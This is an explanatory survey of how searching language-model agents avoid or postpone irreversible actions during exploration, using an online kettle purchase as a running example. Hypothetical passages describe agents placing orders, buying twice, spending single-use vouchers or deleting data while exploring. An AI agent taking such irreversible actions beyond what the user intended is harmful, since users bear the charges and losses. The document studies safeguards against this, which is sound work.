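# Excluding Irreversible Actions from Exploration in Language-Model Agent Search

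## Why searching agents need to know which actions can be undone

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, and software tools such as a web browser or database client carry them out. The agent works in a loop. On the web, the model receives an observation, usually a screenshot of the current page or a text outline of its elements, and responds with one action, such as clicking a button, typing text or opening an address. The browser executes the action, and the resulting page provides the next observation. The loop ends when the model issues a stop action or the agent runs out of steps.

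An agent that runs this loop without backtracking chooses each action based on the current page, and an early mistake can spoil every later step. Some agents therefore search by trying several actions from the same page, comparing where each one leads, and returning to the most promising. This works only if the agent can go back, and some important actions on ordinary websites can't be undone.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy an online shop's cheapest kettle that holds at least 1.5 litres. The shop has a search box, filters, a basket, a voucher field and a button labelled "Place order". Delivery charges are added only in the basket, so the agent has to add several kettles to the basket to compare their total prices before buying one.

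### Tree search on a website

In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) built the first search of this kind that improved results on realistic web tasks, and later work on web agents often compares against it. It is a best-first search, which means it always continues from the state that currently looks best. At each page, the system samples 20 responses from the language model and keeps the five most frequent actions. Each of these opens a branch, one of the alternative actions the search tries from the same state.

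A value function estimates how close a state is to completing the task. Koh and colleagues write it as v = f(I, o₁, …, oₚ), where I is the user's instruction and o₁ to oₚ are the observations leading to the state. In practice, it is a second prompt to a multimodal model, which scores the state from the screenshots as success (1), failure but on the right track (0.5), or failure (0). The system averages 20 of these scores. For example, six successes, ten "on track" and four failures would average 0.55.

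The frontier is the list of candidates that the search has generated and not yet explored, sorted by value. One round of the search runs as follows:

1. The search takes the best state off the frontier, returns to it and scores it. If the score is the highest so far, the search remembers this state.
2. If the score reaches a set threshold, or the budget of 20 expansions is used up, the search stops and the agent goes to the best state it has found.
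3. Otherwise, if the path is still shorter than five actions, the model proposes five candidates. The search executes each one and adds the five resulting states to the frontier with their parent's score. (Scoring them at once would have required still more going back and forth.)

Step 1 includes backtracking, which means returning to an earlier state to try another branch. The problem starts in step 3, because the published algorithm executes a candidate action to find out whether it was a good choice. With five candidates per round and a budget of 20, the search can execute close to a hundred actions to find a five-action path.

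With GPT-4o as the model, search raised the agent's success rate from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of popular kinds of website. On VisualWebArena, a related benchmark of 910 tasks that involve images, the rate rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. More search helped further. On a subset of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, the agent solved 24.5% without search, 32.0% with a budget of five expansions and 37.0% with a budget of 20.

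These scores are now out of date. The original paper, *WebArena* (2023), reported scores of 14.41% for GPT-4 and 78.24% for humans. In *Web$hell* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues reached 67.9% on WebArena-Verified, a later version of the benchmark, using a better interface to web pages, a plain request-and-response loop and the model GPT-5.6 Luna. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), which uses a newer and different set of tasks, reported 62.3% for the best agents. So a web agent no longer needs tree search to do well on such tasks. However, researchers still build search into agents, and any search that acts in the real environment faces the problem of how to return to an earlier state.

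### A copy can be reset, a live shop cannot

To let their agent backtrack, Koh and colleagues store the sequence of actions that led from the start to each state. To return to a state, the system resets the environment and executes the whole sequence again. They rejected the simpler option of pressing the browser's "back" button because it can lose the scroll position and any text already typed into the page. Replaying actions is slow. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured an average of 786 seconds per shopping task on VisualWebArena for the searching agent, against 88 seconds for one that didn't search.

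Reset and replay suits a benchmark because the researchers run the websites themselves. Many WebArena tasks change the sites, such as one that asks the agent to post a notice in a forum, and the installation notes (mirrored on Ecosyste.ms) include an instruction to restore the sites to their initial state after a full evaluation. Gu and colleagues object that nobody can reset a real website to undo what an agent has done, such as submitting an order, creating an account or changing privacy settings on Amazon. For this reason, they considered tree search infeasible on their two benchmarks of real websites and compared it with their own method only on VisualWebArena. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite them for the same point in *Navigating the Infinite Dynamic Web Space* and let their agent steer itself back with ordinary navigation.

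Suppose the agent in the kettle shop has put a first kettle in the basket, and the search generates five candidate actions. "Place order" is very likely among them, since the task is to buy a kettle. The search executes all five before scoring the results, so it would place the order before it had finished comparing kettles. On a benchmark, the next reset would erase the order, but a live shop would already have charged the card.

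A less serious fault would appear even earlier. If the agent replays a stored path without a reset, each replay of "Add to basket" adds another kettle. The agent could easily remove the first one, but replay alone does not do that, so the search also has to undo actions that are reversible.

Koh and colleagues state the limitation themselves. For real-world deployment, they write, the search space must exclude destructive actions, by which they mean actions that change a website irreversibly and are hard to backtrack from. Placing an order is their example. They suggest several remedies for later work:

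- a classifier that predicts which actions are destructive and keeps the search from expanding there
- hand-written rules, where the developer knows the application and can put certain pages off limits
- a constraint inside the value function
- a world model, that is, a model that predicts the result of an action so that the search can try it in simulation

The third suggestion would not work with the algorithm's current value function, which scores a state from the screenshots on the way to it. The function could give the "Thank you for your order" page a low score only after the order had been placed. To prevent the order, it would have to judge the action before the browser executes it, as the classifier does.

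There is a good argument for placing the constraint in a tree search, which proceeds one action at a time and so can stop to check an action before taking it. Running several complete attempts and picking the best would require each attempt to finish before it could be scored, and in a shopping task finishing includes making the purchase. In *WebOperator*, Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) present a system that postpones irreversible actions, and they criticise earlier tree searches for assuming that every action is reversible. That is a fair criticism of the 2024 algorithm, though not quite fair to its developers, who had identified the problem.

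Actions are easier to undo in programming, where an agent that edits code on an isolated machine can save the whole working folder and restore it later. *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) stores a snapshot of the code repository at every node of its search tree. But being able to restore earlier states reliably does not guarantee that search helps. *Returning to Development States* (2026) compared branching from saved snapshots with making fresh attempts on five command-line tasks, with five runs each. Branching succeeded in 6 of 25 runs, and fresh attempts with the same token budget succeeded in more. In a follow-up on one of the tasks, however, branching rescued 67% of failed first attempts. Snapshots also cover only what is inside the isolated machine, so restoring one does not undo an email the agent has sent.

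### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A search designer has to decide which property of an action matters before excluding any actions. Papers on the subject use four such properties and do not always distinguish between them.

An action is **state-changing** if it alters data that outlast the current page or call. On the web, this means it alters persistent state, which Dihan and colleagues distinguish from temporary state. Persistent state survives leaving or reloading a page: records on the site's server, cookies, and local storage (data that a site keeps in the user's browser). A reload resets temporary state, such as the scroll position, open menus and unsaved form entries. Scrolling through a shop's list of kettles alters only temporary state, but adding a kettle to the basket alters persistent state because the kettle is still there when the agent returns to the page.

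An action is **irreversible** if it changes state and the agent cannot fully undo the effects with the means it has. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out three conditions for an exact restoration. First, a full record of the earlier state must exist. Second, the agent must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The second condition makes reversibility relative to the agent. For example, a shop's administrator may be able to restore a deleted customer account from a backup, while the customer's agent cannot. Most messages fail the third condition, since deleting a post does not undo its effect on people who have already read it.

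Much of what users call undoing is compensation. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, define a reversible action as one with an exact inverse, so that executing the action and then its inverse leaves the world as it was. They call an action "compensable" if its effects can only be made up for, as when a ticket is cancelled for a fee or a correction is sent after a wrong email. They reserve "irreversible" for actions with no practical remedy, such as deleting unique data that has no backup. For a search, it is more useful to separate actions with an exact inverse from all others. A search may try dozens of branches, and if each incurs a fee, the agent has not returned to where it started. A ticket that the agent can cancel only for a fee therefore counts as irreversible.

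Undoing an action often leaves small differences behind, even when the action seems fully reversible. When Waghmare and Sufi created a table with automatic numbering in the database SQLite and then deleted it, an internal bookkeeping table remained. They also found that restoring a saved copy of a file erased anything a colleague had written since the copy was made. Whether such differences matter depends on the task, but an agent that compares only what it sees on the screen will miss them.

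An action is **idempotent** if doing it twice leaves the same state as doing it once. This doesn't determine whether the action can be undone. Deleting a file is idempotent, but it is irreversible if no copy exists. Clicking "Add to basket" is not idempotent, since a second click adds a second kettle, but the agent can take both out again. Idempotence matters for replay, where the search executes the same steps many times, but it doesn't show whether an action is safe to try.

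Zhai and colleagues give the standard formula for idempotence, but use the label for actions that leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file or querying a database, and conclude that these never need undoing. That is true of reading, but a developer who sorted tools by the formula would also put file deletion in that group and wrongly conclude that it never needs undoing. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) treats state-changing actions as irreversible. It describes a system in which a cheap model works ahead and a stronger one steps in at state-changing actions, on the ground that errors there become permanent. That is true of placing an order but not of adding an item to a basket, although calling the stronger model unnecessarily wastes only some time and money.

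Finally, an action is **harmful** if it leaves someone worse off, which is separate from whether it can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi distinguish reversibility from severity because an action with a remedy can still hurt people before the remedy arrives. For search, it matters more that an irreversible action can be harmless. Ordering the right kettle is irreversible but harms nobody, since the user asked for it. A filter for harmful actions would allow the order, which is a mistake during exploration because the agent does not yet know which kettle is the right one.

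The word "destructive" has two meanings in this literature. Koh and colleagues use it for irreversible actions, while Dihan and colleagues use it for any action that modifies persistent state. Adding a kettle to a shopping basket, which can be undone, is destructive only in Dihan and colleagues' sense.

### The kettle purchase, step by step

The table applies these distinctions to the kettle shop. Real shops differ in the details. Some, for instance, save a list of recently viewed products, so even opening a product page leaves a small persistent trace.

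| Step | State it alters | Effect of repeating it | Can the agent undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for "kettle" | Temporary | None | Yes, by returning to the earlier page |
| Set the filter to 1.5 litres or more | Temporary | None | Yes, by clearing the filter |
| Open a product page | Temporary | None | Yes, by going back |
| Add the kettle to the basket | Persistent | A second kettle in the basket | Yes, by removing it |
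| Type a voucher code without applying it | Temporary | None | Yes, by clearing the field |
| Apply a reusable voucher | Persistent | None | Yes, by removing the voucher |
| Apply a single-use voucher | Persistent | None, the shop rejects the code | No, the shop marks the code as spent at once |
| Click "Place order" | Persistent | A second order | No |

The last row stays "No" even if the shop accepts cancellations, because by then the seller has received the order and the bank has processed a payment. A refund some days later compensates for the payment but does not undo it. The agent still needs to click "Place order" to buy the kettle, so it has to leave that button out of its exploration and click it once, when the comparison is finished. That final click is a commit, an action the agent carries out with no intention of going back.

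An agent that misjudges whether an action can be undone can cost the user money. Suppose kettle A costs €24 plus €6 for delivery, and kettle B costs €27 with free delivery. An agent that treats every state-changing action as irreversible won't add a kettle to the basket while searching, so it doesn't see the delivery charge and buys A for €30 instead of B for €27. This error is a false alarm, a reversible action treated as irreversible. An agent that treats "Place order" as safe to explore may buy A, continue searching, and then buy B as well, so the user is charged €57 and has to return a kettle. This error is a miss, an irreversible action treated as safe.

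Applying a voucher code is the hardest of these steps to judge. Reusable and single-use codes go into the same box, and unless the shop prints the terms next to it, the page looks the same for both until the agent clicks "Apply".

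## Search procedures that forbid, postpone or hold irreversible actions

Once a search has recognised a risky action, it can leave the action out of the search, postpone it as long as possible, or draft it and wait for a check before executing it. Working systems exist for all three designs. An agent asked to buy something must still place the order eventually, so the designs differ in when it does so and what it lacks until then.

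Many search procedures do not forbid, postpone or hold irreversible actions. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a survey, notes that the common methods rely on returning to an earlier state, and calls for new methods that can handle irreversible actions. Yet it lists web navigation among the environments where every step is reversible, which is true of a benchmark that researchers can reset but not of a live online shop.

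### Banning flagged actions during exploration

The simplest rule is never to execute a flagged action while exploring. The classifier that Koh and colleagues suggested would have worked this way. *WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) applies a ban in an agent that explores each website once, before it receives any task. During this exploration, the agent builds a map of the site's pages and menus, which it consults later.

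A fixed program, not a language model, chooses the clicks during this exploration. It starts at the homepage, clicks one element after another and records what happens. If a click leads to a new page on the same site, the program adds the address to its list of pages to visit. If a click opens a menu, it explores the menu items in the same way. After each click, it reloads the address it came from.

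A reload resets only temporary state, so this way back works only as long as no click alters persistent state. Before every click, the program therefore applies a filter that skips four kinds of element:

- links to other websites
- login and sign-up links
- links that start a phone call, an email or a print job
- buttons that could alter persistent state, which the program recognises by the HTML type "submit" or by words such as "delete", "remove" and "save"

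The ban ends when the agent receives a task. It can then fill in a form, review the entries and submit them, but it follows a single path instead of searching. In the kettle shop, the map would contain the product pages but probably not the delivery charge, because "Add to basket" is usually a submit button. The agent would find out about the charge only while carrying out the task.

If the filter recognises and bans every state-changing action, exploration leaves the site unchanged, no matter how many pages the program visits or how badly it chooses them. However, the program can't discover what is behind a banned button, even if it is harmless. For example, search boxes often have a submit button, so the filter can prevent the program from seeing a site's search results.

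A ban also leaves open which part of the agent takes the final step. Hwang and colleagues can split the work into two phases because their exploration isn't tied to a task. A search that runs during the task would have to finish comparing options, then pass a plan to another part of the agent, which would click "Place order". If the kettle then turned out to be sold out, the agent would have to start a new search from that point.

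### Postponing them until the search commits

Dihan and colleagues keep flagged actions in the search and try to take them late. Their system, WebOperator, is a best-first search like the one by Koh and colleagues, but its frontier holds actions that the agent has not yet executed, where the 2024 algorithm stored states that it had already reached. One round runs as follows:

1. **Generate.** The language model proposes up to three actions for the current page, each from a different version of the prompt. The system rejects proposals that would fail, such as a click on a disabled button, and asks again.
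2. **Score.** A second prompt estimates how useful each action would be, without executing it.
3. **Merge.** Equivalent proposals become a single candidate, whose score is the sum of theirs.
4. **Classify.** Each candidate is safe, destructive (meaning state-changing) or terminating. A terminating action ends the search with an answer.
5. **Select.** Safe candidates normally go first. Terminating ones wait until the search has come across a set number of them, and state-changing ones wait until no safe candidate is left.
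6. **Return.** If the chosen action belongs to an earlier page, the agent goes back there. If it can't restore the page, it drops the action and chooses another.
7. **Prune.** If the frontier still exceeds its budget, the search keeps only the best-scored state-changing candidate and the best-scored terminating one. If that is not enough, it discards the lowest scores.
8. **Execute.** The browser carries out the action. If the action was state-changing, the search re-roots.

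The score in step 2 comes from a checklist of milestones that the model writes at the start of the task. For each of the L items on the list, the model judges whether the action completes it ("Yes"), makes progress on it ("In Progress") or does neither. The score is the average over the items:

r = (1/L) · Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 · P(In Progress)]

With four items, an action that is certain to complete one and make progress on another scores (1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.375. Scoring actions before executing them removes the main fault of the 2024 algorithm. But the search then relies on a prediction, and some facts, such as kettle A's €6 delivery charge, can't be predicted from the page or found in a checklist.

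When the search re-roots, it empties the frontier, makes the page it has just reached the root of a new tree, and lowers the frontier budget by one, down to a set minimum. It discards the old branches because their stored pages no longer match the state of the site. For example, once a kettle is in the basket, every earlier page that showed an empty basket is out of date. Re-rooting also explains the pruning rule, because executing one state-changing candidate discards all the others, so the search gains little by storing several.

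A second counter limits the number of commitments, or state-changing actions. Once the agent reaches the limit, the search chooses the best terminating candidate, if there is one, over another commitment. In the kettle shop, this could keep the agent from ordering again after it has bought a kettle.

### An exception that can bring the commitment forward

The pseudocode for action selection makes an exception to the rule "safe candidates first" when the frontier exceeds its budget or contains more than one state-changing candidate. The search then takes the top candidate on the list, safe or state-changing, and holds back only terminating ones. The pseudocode doesn't specify how the list is sorted. If safe actions always came first, the exception would have little effect, so we assume below that the list is sorted by score and that postponed candidates stay on it.

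With the published settings, the exception could apply often. The frontier budget is four, and each page yields up to three candidates. After the first round, two of the three candidates remain. If the second page adds three more, the frontier holds five, one over budget, when the next selection is made, because selection comes before pruning. Merging keeps the number lower when the model proposes the same action more than once.

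The table shows how WebOperator's rules apply in the kettle shop example. As before, kettle A costs €30 with delivery and kettle B €27. All scores are invented. State-changing candidates are in bold.

| Current page | Frontier | Rule that applies | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | Open A 0.60, open B 0.55, sort by price 0.40 | Safe first | Open A |
| Kettle A | **Add A to basket 0.70**, open B 0.55, sort by price 0.40, read reviews of A 0.30 | Safe first | Open B |
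| Kettle B | **Add A to basket 0.70**, **add B to basket 0.66**, sort by price 0.40, read reviews of A 0.30, read reviews of B 0.25 | Exception: five candidates, two of them state-changing | Add A to basket |
| Basket with A (new root, budget now 3) | Go to checkout 0.60, open B 0.50, **remove A 0.15** | Safe first | Go to checkout |
| Checkout | **Place order 0.75**, open B 0.50, **remove A 0.15** | Exception: two state-changing candidates | Place order |

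On the page for kettle A, postponement works as intended. The agent looks at kettle B first, although "Add to basket" has the highest score, partly because two of the three prompts produced it and the search added their scores of 0.35 each. At the checkout, the exception costs the user money. The agent orders kettle A for €30 although a safe candidate, opening the page for kettle B, was still on the list. Under the plain rule, it would have opened that page first and could then have found that B costs only €27.

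The example shows that a low-scored action can weaken the protection. "Remove A" scores only 0.15 and would not be chosen, but it triggers the exception because it is the second state-changing candidate on the list. The example doesn't show how often this goes wrong, since with other scores the agent might have bought the right kettle. The exception is probably meant to keep the agent from browsing safe pages forever when the task requires a commitment. A designer who cared more about irreversible actions could count only those and ignore changes to the basket.

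WebOperator can't do that, because it puts "Add to basket" in the same class as "Place order". Treating a reversible action as irreversible is safe, but comparing both kettles properly would then take four commitments: adding A, adding B, removing A and placing the order. Each one discards the tree, shrinks the frontier and counts towards the limit after which the search prioritises stopping, so a low limit could end the task before the agent has ordered anything.

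Dihan and colleagues acknowledge in their error analysis that a state-changing action can prevent the agent from reaching states it needs for a correct solution, and that their thresholds don't prevent every such case. The procedure doesn't review an action after selecting it, so whether the agent takes the right one depends on the scores.

### Returning without a reset

An agent that postpones irreversible actions also needs a way to return to earlier states without resetting the site. WebOperator marks a page as a checkpoint if its address differs from the previous page's and it looks the same after a reload. To go back, the agent opens the nearest checkpoint by its address and repeats only the few steps after it, such as scrolling or filling in a field.

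The system does this in a second browser tab. At each step, it compares the page with the copy it stored on the first visit, checking only the element that the next action needs and the surrounding part of the page. If the element is missing or different, the system closes the second tab and leaves the original tab unchanged. On very dynamic sites, the check may fail every time, and the search then follows a single path, as an ordinary agent would.

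Backtracking in a second tab protects only temporary state, because both tabs use the same login and the same server. Dihan and colleagues therefore go too far in calling it a reliable backup for cases where the system has failed to recognise a state-changing action. If the system has classified a click on "Add to basket" as safe and repeats it while backtracking, a second kettle is in the basket before the comparison can detect a difference.

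### Holding a drafted action until a check has passed

In a third design, the agent decides on an action and writes it out in full, but a check has to pass before any tool executes it. SpecAgent, the system described in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, divides this work between a small, cheap language model and a large one:

1. The small model drafts one step after another. It executes each read, such as looking up an order, at once, so that the next step can build on a real result.
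2. At the first state-changing action it stops, and the system holds that action. If the draft reaches a set length of six or eight steps and contains only reads, the system accepts it without review.
3. The large model reads the history and the draft in a single pass. It decides how many steps to accept, counting from the beginning. If it rejects one, it gives a reason and, where possible, a replacement.
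4. If the large model accepts everything, the system executes the held action. Otherwise the system keeps the accepted steps, discards the rest and executes the replacement. If there is no valid replacement, the large model writes the next step itself.

For example, a customer asks for a refund. The small model looks up the customer, the order and the shop's policy, and then drafts an exchange. The large model accepts the three lookups, but rejects the exchange before it reaches the shop's database and replaces it with a refund.

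The large model accepts only an unbroken run of steps from the start, because each step builds on the results of earlier ones. If step three is a mistake, step four may look sensible but rest on a false premise. The large model checks whether each step is a valid move towards the goal, not whether it would have written the same step, since two different lookups can work equally well.

The check comes just before the first write because the system can delete a wrong read from the history, but a wrong write remains in the database. An earlier check would use the large model on harmless steps, and a later one could not prevent the write. In an experiment on customer-service tasks, reviewing every draft, including those with only reads, more than tripled the number of calls to the large model and lowered the success rate.

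How much the review costs depends on how often the large model agrees. Let p be the probability that it accepts a drafted step, n the number of steps in a draft, v/d the length of a verdict relative to a step that the large model writes itself, and ρ the share of rejections that need a separate repair. The large model's time per completed step, compared with writing every step itself, is then

R = (1 − p)/(1 − pⁿ) · v/d + ρ(1 − p)

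The first term divides the work of a verdict among the steps it approves, and the second adds the work of repairs. On airline customer-service tasks, a verdict was 0.67 times as long as an ordinary step. For six-step drafts in which every rejection needs a separate repair, R is about 0.24 if the large model accepts 90% of steps, so the large model works for about a quarter of the time. If it accepts only 50%, R rises to 0.84 and most of the saving is gone. The formula leaves out the small model's time and treats the steps as independent, which is a rough approximation.

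SpecAgent guarantees only that no action it has classified as state-changing runs before review. A misclassified write runs at once. The large model can also approve a bad action, and its own replacement actions run without a second review. On the customer-service benchmarks, the system doesn't hold replies to the customer, although they can't be unsent, on the grounds that a reply leaves the database unchanged. Holding replies too more than tripled the calls to the large model without improving the results. Sending replies without review is reasonable on a benchmark with a simulated customer, but a real customer might act on a wrong promise.

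WebOperator compares several alternatives but commits based only on a score. SpecAgent has a stronger model examine each commitment, but it follows a single line of steps and doesn't compare alternatives. A search could combine the two approaches by postponing an irreversible action such as "Place order" as long as possible, then having a stronger model review it.

*Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) holds actions for a different reason: its voice-assistant agents start work while the user is still speaking, so an early tool call may be based on an incomplete request. The developers label each tool by hand as safe or unsafe to run early. Read-only tools run immediately. Calls to unsafe tools wait, and until a call runs, the model can overwrite it or cancel it by its number. Cancelling a call also cancels any calls that depend on it.

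Suppose a user says, "Tell Anna I'll be ten minutes late", and after a pause adds, "no, make that twenty". The agent can draft the message during the pause and correct it afterwards, and Anna receives only the corrected version. The held calls start once the user has finished speaking and the model has either moved on to a new call or paused because it has nothing left to change. Hooper and colleagues took the idea from computer processors, which also buffer writes to memory until the instruction is final.

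Having the model pause before it sends a message protects against acting on incomplete information, but not against a bad decision. The model's own pause counts as confirmation, so nobody reviews the decision and the user doesn't see the message before it goes out.

### Three conditions for running a step early

Both of these systems speculate, meaning that they start work before it is clear whether the work will be needed. Speculation usually hides delay. The agent guesses the next step and starts on it while a slow model or tool is still busy, then discards the result if the guess was wrong. Tree search executes several alternatives to compare them. Both methods execute actions that the agent may later abandon, so both need a rule for which actions to exclude.

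Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, gives such a rule for workflows in which each step uses the output of the one before. The system guesses that output and starts the next step early. If the guess turns out to be wrong, the system runs the step again with the right input. Fareed allows this only if the step meets at least one of three conditions:

- **It has no side effects.** The step only generates text or reads data, so a wrong guess wastes nothing but computation.
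- **It is idempotent under a natural key.** The step writes to a record with a fixed identifier, and the corrected run overwrites what the first run wrote.
- **It is staged behind a commit barrier.** The system keeps the effect back, for instance as a draft, an open database transaction or a message in a queue, and releases it only after a check has confirmed the guess.

A step that meets none of them, such as sending an email or charging a card, must never run early, however likely the guess is to be right. The reason lies in the formula that decides whether speculation is worthwhile:

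EV = P · L − (1 − P) · C

P is the probability that the guess is useful, L the value of the time saved and C the price of the computation. The system speculates if EV is at least (1 − α) · C, where the operator sets α between 0 (save money) and 1 (save time). If P = 0.9, L = $0.05 and C = $0.02, EV is 0.9 · $0.05 − 0.1 · $0.02 = $0.043, which is above the threshold for every α. If the step also charges a customer $30, EV stays the same because C covers only computation, but one guess in ten leads to a wrong charge, an average of $3 per attempt.

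A developer could try to add the harm to C, but would then have to put a price on every wrong email and deletion, and a small error in P could outweigh the few cents saved. Fareed therefore requires the three conditions to be met before the calculation. This is sounder, at least when the gain is only a few seconds.

The second condition is the weakest because it relies on the corrected run writing to the same record. Suppose an agent updates a customer's address before an earlier step has identified which customer wrote in. If the agent guesses the wrong customer, the corrected run updates a different record and the wrong address remains in the first customer's record. Read strictly, Fareed's condition rules out this update, but a developer who checks only that repeating the call is harmless would allow it. *SPECMEM* (2026), which also runs tools early, is stricter and defers irreversible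 calls even if they are idempotent.

The second condition doesn't help in a tree search. Speculation always ends with a corrected run that can overwrite the wrong result, but a search may end on a branch that never touches the record, which leaves the abandoned branch's write in place. Only the conditions on side effects and staging carry over to exploration.

A tool call that only reads data can still have an irreversible effect. *Ghost Tool Calls* (2026) raises the issue of privacy, because an agent may make an early call for a branch that it then abandons. By then the outside service has received the query, and the agent cannot take back what the query disclosed.

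### Staging changes in a private copy

Staging is the most useful of the three conditions for programming, where most effects are changes to files. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs guessed tool calls in private copy-on-write layers. Each layer sits on top of the working folder and stores only what the call changes, so the real files stay as they are. Two calls can change the same file in different ways without affecting each other, which a search needs to try out branches.

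Before the system publishes a result, it checks four things:

- whether the agent now wants exactly the action that the guess carried out
- whether the files that the call read are still current
- whether the output has a form that the system can compare reliably
- whether the changes still apply

In one recorded run, the system checked the syntax of a program file ahead of time, and the agent then edited the same file. The second check failed because the early syntax check had read the old version. The system discarded the early result and ran the syntax check again.

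Calls that the system can't isolate or trace, which Yu and colleagues call speculation barriers, run only after everything before them has finished. They include actions with irreversible effects, service restarts, and final submissions. The private layer also blocks anything that would leave the machine, such as data sent over the network. *AOSpec* (2026) similarly lets tools with side effects run early inside a sandbox but excludes effects that the sandbox can't contain.

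In an audit of 4,010 checks, Yu and colleagues found no case in which the system had published a result it should have rejected, and tasks on two programming benchmarks ran 1.31 and 1.35 times as fast. The method depends on knowing which files a call has read and written, which a runtime can record on its own machine. A web agent can't see what its actions read and write on a shop's server, and it can't place an order in a private copy of the shop.

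### Tapping live buttons and relying on rollback

*MobileExplorer* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explores on a smartphone without excluding any actions. The agent runs entirely on the device. On a Samsung Galaxy S24, its small vision-language model takes about 40 seconds per step, while a tap takes one or two seconds. While it waits for the model, MobileExplorer taps elements on the screen, records what appears and passes the findings to the model as hints for its next step.

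The system lists all clickable elements on the screen and ranks them by how closely their labels match the task, lowering the rank of those it has already tried. It then taps them in order, up to a limited depth, until time runs out. It does not filter out risky elements and may even rank them higher, because few labels in a shopping app match the task of buying a kettle as well as "Place order".

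The search depends on rollback, which has two levels. The agent first presses "Back" as many times as needed and compares the current screen with the starting screen using perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that are similar when two images look similar. If the screens differ too much, the agent goes to the home screen and repeats the actions that led to the starting point.

Both levels restore the screen but not the data. After a tap on "Delete", pressing "Back" may lead to a screen that looks almost the same except for one missing entry. The comparison deliberately tolerates small differences, so it may miss the deletion. The second level can also cause damage, because it replays actions without a reset and so could add a kettle to the basket twice.

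Huang and colleagues show that rollback helps the agent navigate. Without it, the success rate on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real Android apps, fell from 50.9% to 39.7%. The main tests ran in an emulator, a simulated phone on a computer, where a mistaken tap harms nobody. A smaller study used a real phone, with tasks such as searching for sights, using a stopwatch, writing a note and switching Bluetooth on or off. Neither the main tests nor the smaller study measured whether exploration left changes in the apps' data.

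The agent did better than its baseline at searching and finding information, but slightly worse at entering and editing data. Huang and colleagues explain that entering and editing data requires a fixed sequence of steps and benefits little from exploration. However, taps that altered the data during exploration would produce the same pattern, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

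## Formal arguments: what exclusion guarantees and what it costs

MobileExplorer relies on rollback after every tap, while WebOperator discards its search tree after every state-changing action. The guarantees such designs can offer depend on which states the agent can still reach. *Agent-Centered Search* explains why this matters only to an agent that searches by acting. Such an agent has to execute the actions that lead to a state and may not have learned how to undo its last step, while a program that searches in memory can jump from one state to any other.

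### The condition for keeping every branch open

After each action it explores, the agent must still be able to reach every state on the frontier (or, if the frontier holds actions, every page where one of them starts). This condition holds at the start because the agent is already at the only state on the frontier. If every explored action preserves the condition, it holds after any number of steps. The search is then sound, meaning that the agent can carry out whichever branch the search selects, and exploring a bad branch wastes only time.

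The condition allows some state changes, such as adding a kettle to the basket, because the agent can reverse them, in this case by taking the kettle out. How much effort undoing an action may take is a separate choice. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) calls an action reversible within a budget k if the agent can undo its outcomes at a cost of at most k. If an action takes 40 clicks to undo and the search allows only five, the action is reversible, but not within that budget.

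Classic work on online search, where an agent alternates between planning and acting, uses a weaker condition. *On Backtracking in Real-time Heuristic Search* (2009) assumes that some goal is reachable from every state, and calls an algorithm complete if it necessarily reaches a goal after finitely many steps. A state from which no goal is reachable is a dead end. *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (2018) shows that existing methods can perform poorly where dead ends exist. It introduces methods that guarantee safety, but only in domains with certain properties.

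The two conditions differ in the kettle shop. If the user wants any kettle under €35, buying kettle A for €30 is not a dead end, although it removes the option of buying only B. If the user wants the cheapest kettle, the same purchase is a dead end. Keeping the whole frontier reachable protects the user in both cases, which helps because the agent may not yet know which purchase would be a mistake.

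### How one missed write breaks it

Let (p, t) be a state with persistent part p and temporary part t. Suppose the search has changed only temporary state, so its frontier consists of (p, t₁), (p, t₂), …, (p, tₙ). If the agent executes an irreversible action it mistook for safe, p becomes p′ and the agent cannot return to p. All n frontier states then become unreachable, including those on branches unrelated to the mistake.

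Many of these losses are harmless, since a change to the basket doesn't affect a product's reviews. Others change the result. Suppose the user has a single-use €5 voucher, and the agent applies it to kettle A to see the total, which falls from €30 to €25. The agent then turns to kettle B, expecting to pay €22 instead of €27, but the shop has already marked the voucher as used. The search still lists kettle B at €22 as the best outcome, although that price is no longer available.

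Re-rooting, as in WebOperator, restores the condition because the new frontier contains only states that the agent can reach from (p′, t′). However, it discards every alternative found so far, and the voucher remains spent. Re-rooting also happens only if the search detects the write. Even a correctly re-rooted search can fail if its new root is a dead end.

*Cordon* (2026), a system that groups an agent's tool calls into transactions, draws the boundary of such guarantees explicitly. Its commit rule is

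commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

In *Cordon*, a transaction T may commit only if it is valid under the current constraints Cₜ (the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy), its external effects E are still pending, and the system can restore the local state W and D. Rollback covers only that local state. Once an external effect has left the system, *Cordon* can only record it or compensate for it.

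### Why it is hard to label single actions

A search that excludes irreversible actions needs a label for each action, but an action's safety can depend on what the agent does before and after it. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore define safety for a whole policy, meaning a rule that selects an action in every state. A policy is δ-safe if the agent could stop exploring at a random time T and still return to its starting state s₀ with probability at least δ:

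P(the agent returns to s₀ from S_T) ≥ δ

In one example, a safe and an unsafe policy take the same first action and pass through the same state, but the unsafe policy then repeats another action until it ends in a trap. No list of forbidden states or first actions separates the two policies. A website that locks an account after five wrong voucher codes would have the same structure. A designer could add the number of failed attempts to the state and forbid a fifth, but would first have to know that the limit exists.

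Moldovan and Abbeel also show that an action can be unsafe even when a way back exists. In their example, the agent knows that one of two routes leads home but not which one, so setting out is unsafe. Similarly, a subscription's cancellation procedure doesn't help a web agent that can't find it.

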